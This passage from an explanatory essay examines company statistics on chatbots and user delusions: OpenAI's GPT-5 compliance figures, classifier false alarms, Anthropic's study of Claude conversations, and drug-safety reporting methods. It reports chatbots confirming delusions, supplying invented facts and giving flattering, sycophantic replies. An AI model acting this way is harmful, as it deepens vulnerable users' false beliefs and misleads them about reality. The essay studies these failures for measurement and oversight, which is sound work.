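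These percentages describe users, not how often ChatGPT fails. In an example from OpenAI, a user says that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts, and ChatGPT gently tells him that no aircraft can do this. He would presumably count towards the 0.07% whether or not ChatGPT agreed with him.

The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have it, so 560,000 could show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

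OpenAI reported separately on how well ChatGPT responded. It compared an updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version, in real conversations and on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations per area, and counted replies that did not fully comply with its guidelines.

| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies, real use | Compliant on hard test, before | Compliant on hard test, after |
|---|---|---|---|
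| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose test conversations that were highly likely to produce bad replies, so the 27% doesn't mean that the August version mishandled nearly three-quarters of real conversations about psychosis. For real use, OpenAI published only the relative falls in bad replies, as it had for sycophancy in GPT-5. Among 250,000 messages a day, a 65% fall would leave about 26,000 bad replies if the earlier rate was 30%, but fewer than 900 if it was 1%. "Not fully compliant" could also cover anything from failing to suggest a doctor to agreeing with a delusion.

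Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies gave some independent support for the improvement. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the area. They agreed with one another about 71% to 77% of the time, so any such failure rate depends partly on who is judging.

### Why rare events produce false alarms

Nobody can read billions of messages, so companies use automatic classifiers to find the concerning ones. When an event is rare, even a highly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 shows a delusion, and that a classifier detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 92% of its flags would be false alarms.

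| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No delusion | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8% of the flags are right. Someone who reported the flagged share as the rate of delusions would get 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate. A company that knows its classifier's errors can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

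With the numbers above, this formula gives 0.1%, the true rate. If the company believed its false-alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give 0.21%, more than double the true rate. Measuring a false-alarm rate that precisely requires people to check a great many conversations by hand.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate as its 0.01% of messages. For half of the flags to be right at that rate, the false-alarm rate would also have to be around 0.01%. In its post, OpenAI doesn't give the false-alarm rate or explain whether it corrected for it.

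Each message a person sends is another chance for the classifier to flag that person by mistake. A typical ChatGPT user sent roughly 25 messages a week in 2025. If the classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, and OpenAI counted anyone with a single flagged message, about 0.025% of users would be counted by mistake each week, which is over a third of the 0.07% reported. OpenAI may have required more than one flagged message, and its classifier also misses real cases, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

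### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's count came closer to measuring the chatbot's own failures. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations on Claude's website from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe something false, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values.

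A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* gives approximate rates per conversation.

| Category | A severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
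| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many personal decisions to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In some severe cases of reality distortion, Claude answered claims of persecution or divine identity with words such as "CONFIRMED". But the category is much wider than psychosis. Across moderate and severe cases, the most common subject was another person's thoughts or feelings, such as whether a romantic interest secretly cared for the user. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* nevertheless presented the study as a first indication of how common breaks with reality were.

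Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because they usually couldn't see what happened to users afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, they found signs that users had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions they seemed to regret, often sending a message that Claude had drafted. They consider these figures lower bounds because few people return to a chatbot to report harm.

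The rates are averages over very different kinds of use. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the sample. A chatbot used mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude even if it responded to each request as Claude would.

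The count of about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion has a sampling error of only about 6% either way, but classification errors could be far larger. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with human ones on seven scales for 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is reassuring for broad patterns, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a small false-alarm rate. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as it found in total. If it had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe cases.

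The counts may also miss some cases. In a separate test, Haiku removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn that their figures are not precise estimates.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users who rated conversations may also have changed. Users rated these conversations thumbs-up more often than average, including those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. OpenAI had run into the same problem with GPT-4o, when users approved of flattering replies.

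The two companies' counts can't be combined to calculate how often a chatbot responds badly when a user expresses a delusion. OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis but didn't publish how often ChatGPT responded badly to them. Anthropic estimated how often Claude distorted reality but didn't count the conversations in which a user expressed a delusion and Claude responded well. Suppose all of Anthropic's severe cases, 0.076% of conversations, involved a user with a delusion. Claude's rate of severe failure in conversations with delusions would be 76% if users expressed them in 0.1% of all conversations, and 7.6% if they did so in 1%.

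### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have long had to judge harm from incomplete reports. After a drug goes on sale, patients and doctors can report suspected side effects, but many never do. Regulators may not know how many people take the drug, since sales figures count packs, not patients. A hundred reports of liver damage could come from a drug taken by 1,000 people or by 10 million, and some of the damage may have other causes. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore warns that its database of reports can't show how often a side effect occurs.

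Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes a thyroid drug in New Zealand that had prompted 14 reports of problems in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and the media covered patients' complaints, more than 1,400 reports arrived in 18 months. The monthly rate had risen about 2,000-fold, although the active ingredient was the same. Some patients may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but such trouble surely did not become 2,000 times as common. The surge in stories about "AI psychosis" in the summer of 2025 is similarly poor evidence of how fast the problem was growing.

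When regulators don't know how many patients took a drug, they compare reports about it with reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio measures whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. This table uses invented numbers.

| | Liver damage | Other side effects | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
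| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver damage makes up 4% of the reports about Drug A and 1% of the reports about other drugs, so the ratio is 4. Under a common rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, a ratio of at least 2 is a reason to investigate if there are three or more cases and chance is an unlikely explanation according to a statistical test.

If people become ten times as likely to report every side effect of Drug A, the ratio stays the same, because both 40 and 1,000 grow tenfold. But if a newspaper story about liver damage prompts 60 extra reports of that one problem, the ratio rises to 9.4 without any change in the drug. The ratio can also hide a real danger. If patients sent in 9,000 more reports of headaches from Drug A, the share for liver damage would fall to 0.4%, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 0.4.

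An agency that collected complaints about chatbots could make the same comparison by checking whether delusions make up a larger share of complaints about ChatGPT than of complaints about its rivals, but there are currently too few complaints. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that a chatbot had caused or amplified delusions. It also notes that nearly all the known cases involved ChatGPT, which is the most widely used chatbot and the one in most of the news stories. Comparing shares would help correct for ChatGPT's larger number of users, but not for the publicity.

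### What incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the press. One entry groups several articles about chatbots and mental health with OpenAI's October 2025 post, which the database labels a response to the incident. Grouping reports this way keeps ten articles about one event from looking like ten events. Researchers can also search the database's dated records for repeated causes and for earlier cases of failures that companies call unprecedented.

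It contains only the failures that somebody reported, not the conversations that went well, so it can't provide failure rates. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. The same entry includes a *Wired* article about OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users may show signs of a crisis every week, so one entry can stand for a single person or a large population. If the number of entries about delusions doubled in a year, the cause could be more harm, more users, more journalists covering the subject or more volunteers adding entries.

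### Who can check the companies' figures

Production logs could answer many of these questions, but only if someone examines them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that while ChatGPT was drawing users into disturbing conversations in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

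When OpenAI did publish figures, critics questioned whether the public should rely on them. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, cites them alongside an opinion article that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published in the *New York Times* a day later. Adler argued that people deserve more than a company's word that it has fixed such problems, and wanted OpenAI to publish its mental health figures regularly. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, but it is little evidence of how many a chatbot has harmed.

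OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing numbers that were bound to produce alarming headlines, and Anthropic for reporting an unfavourable trend in its own product. But each company chose what to count, which weeks to cover and which results to release. OpenAI's post gives no figures for earlier months. A weekly series from the start of 2025 would show whether signs of psychosis became more common after the April update to GPT-4o and rarer after the rollback. That would be much better evidence about the chatbot's influence than a single estimate from October. OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with the October figures, because its definitions would change.

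The companies have a serious argument for keeping the logs closed, since conversations about suicide and delusions are among the most private people have. Courts can order the release of individual conversations, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count five wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI. But each lawsuit opens the records of one person who has already come to serious harm, so we can't calculate a rate from lawsuits either.

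Recent laws give outsiders a little more information. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A low number could mean that few users were in crisis or that the chatbot missed most who were. Another California law of 2025, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these as involving catastrophic risks, so a user's delusion would not normally qualify. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they monitor companion chatbots for harm, but the answers go to the agency rather than to independent researchers.

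The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further. Since 29 October 2025, it has allowed approved researchers to request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks that include harm to mental health. The law covers X, where Grok posts its replies, but it covers ChatGPT only if the European Commission designates it as such a service. Researchers would also have to show they could protect users' privacy.

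Outsiders might not have to read anyone's conversations. In the US drug regulator's Sentinel system, insurers and hospitals keep their patients' records, run the regulator's analyses on them and return the totals. A chatbot company could do the same with definitions chosen by an independent body. Sharma and colleagues have published the prompts they used to classify Claude's conversations, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own logs. An auditor would still need to check a sample of the results by hand, including conversations the classifier had not flagged.
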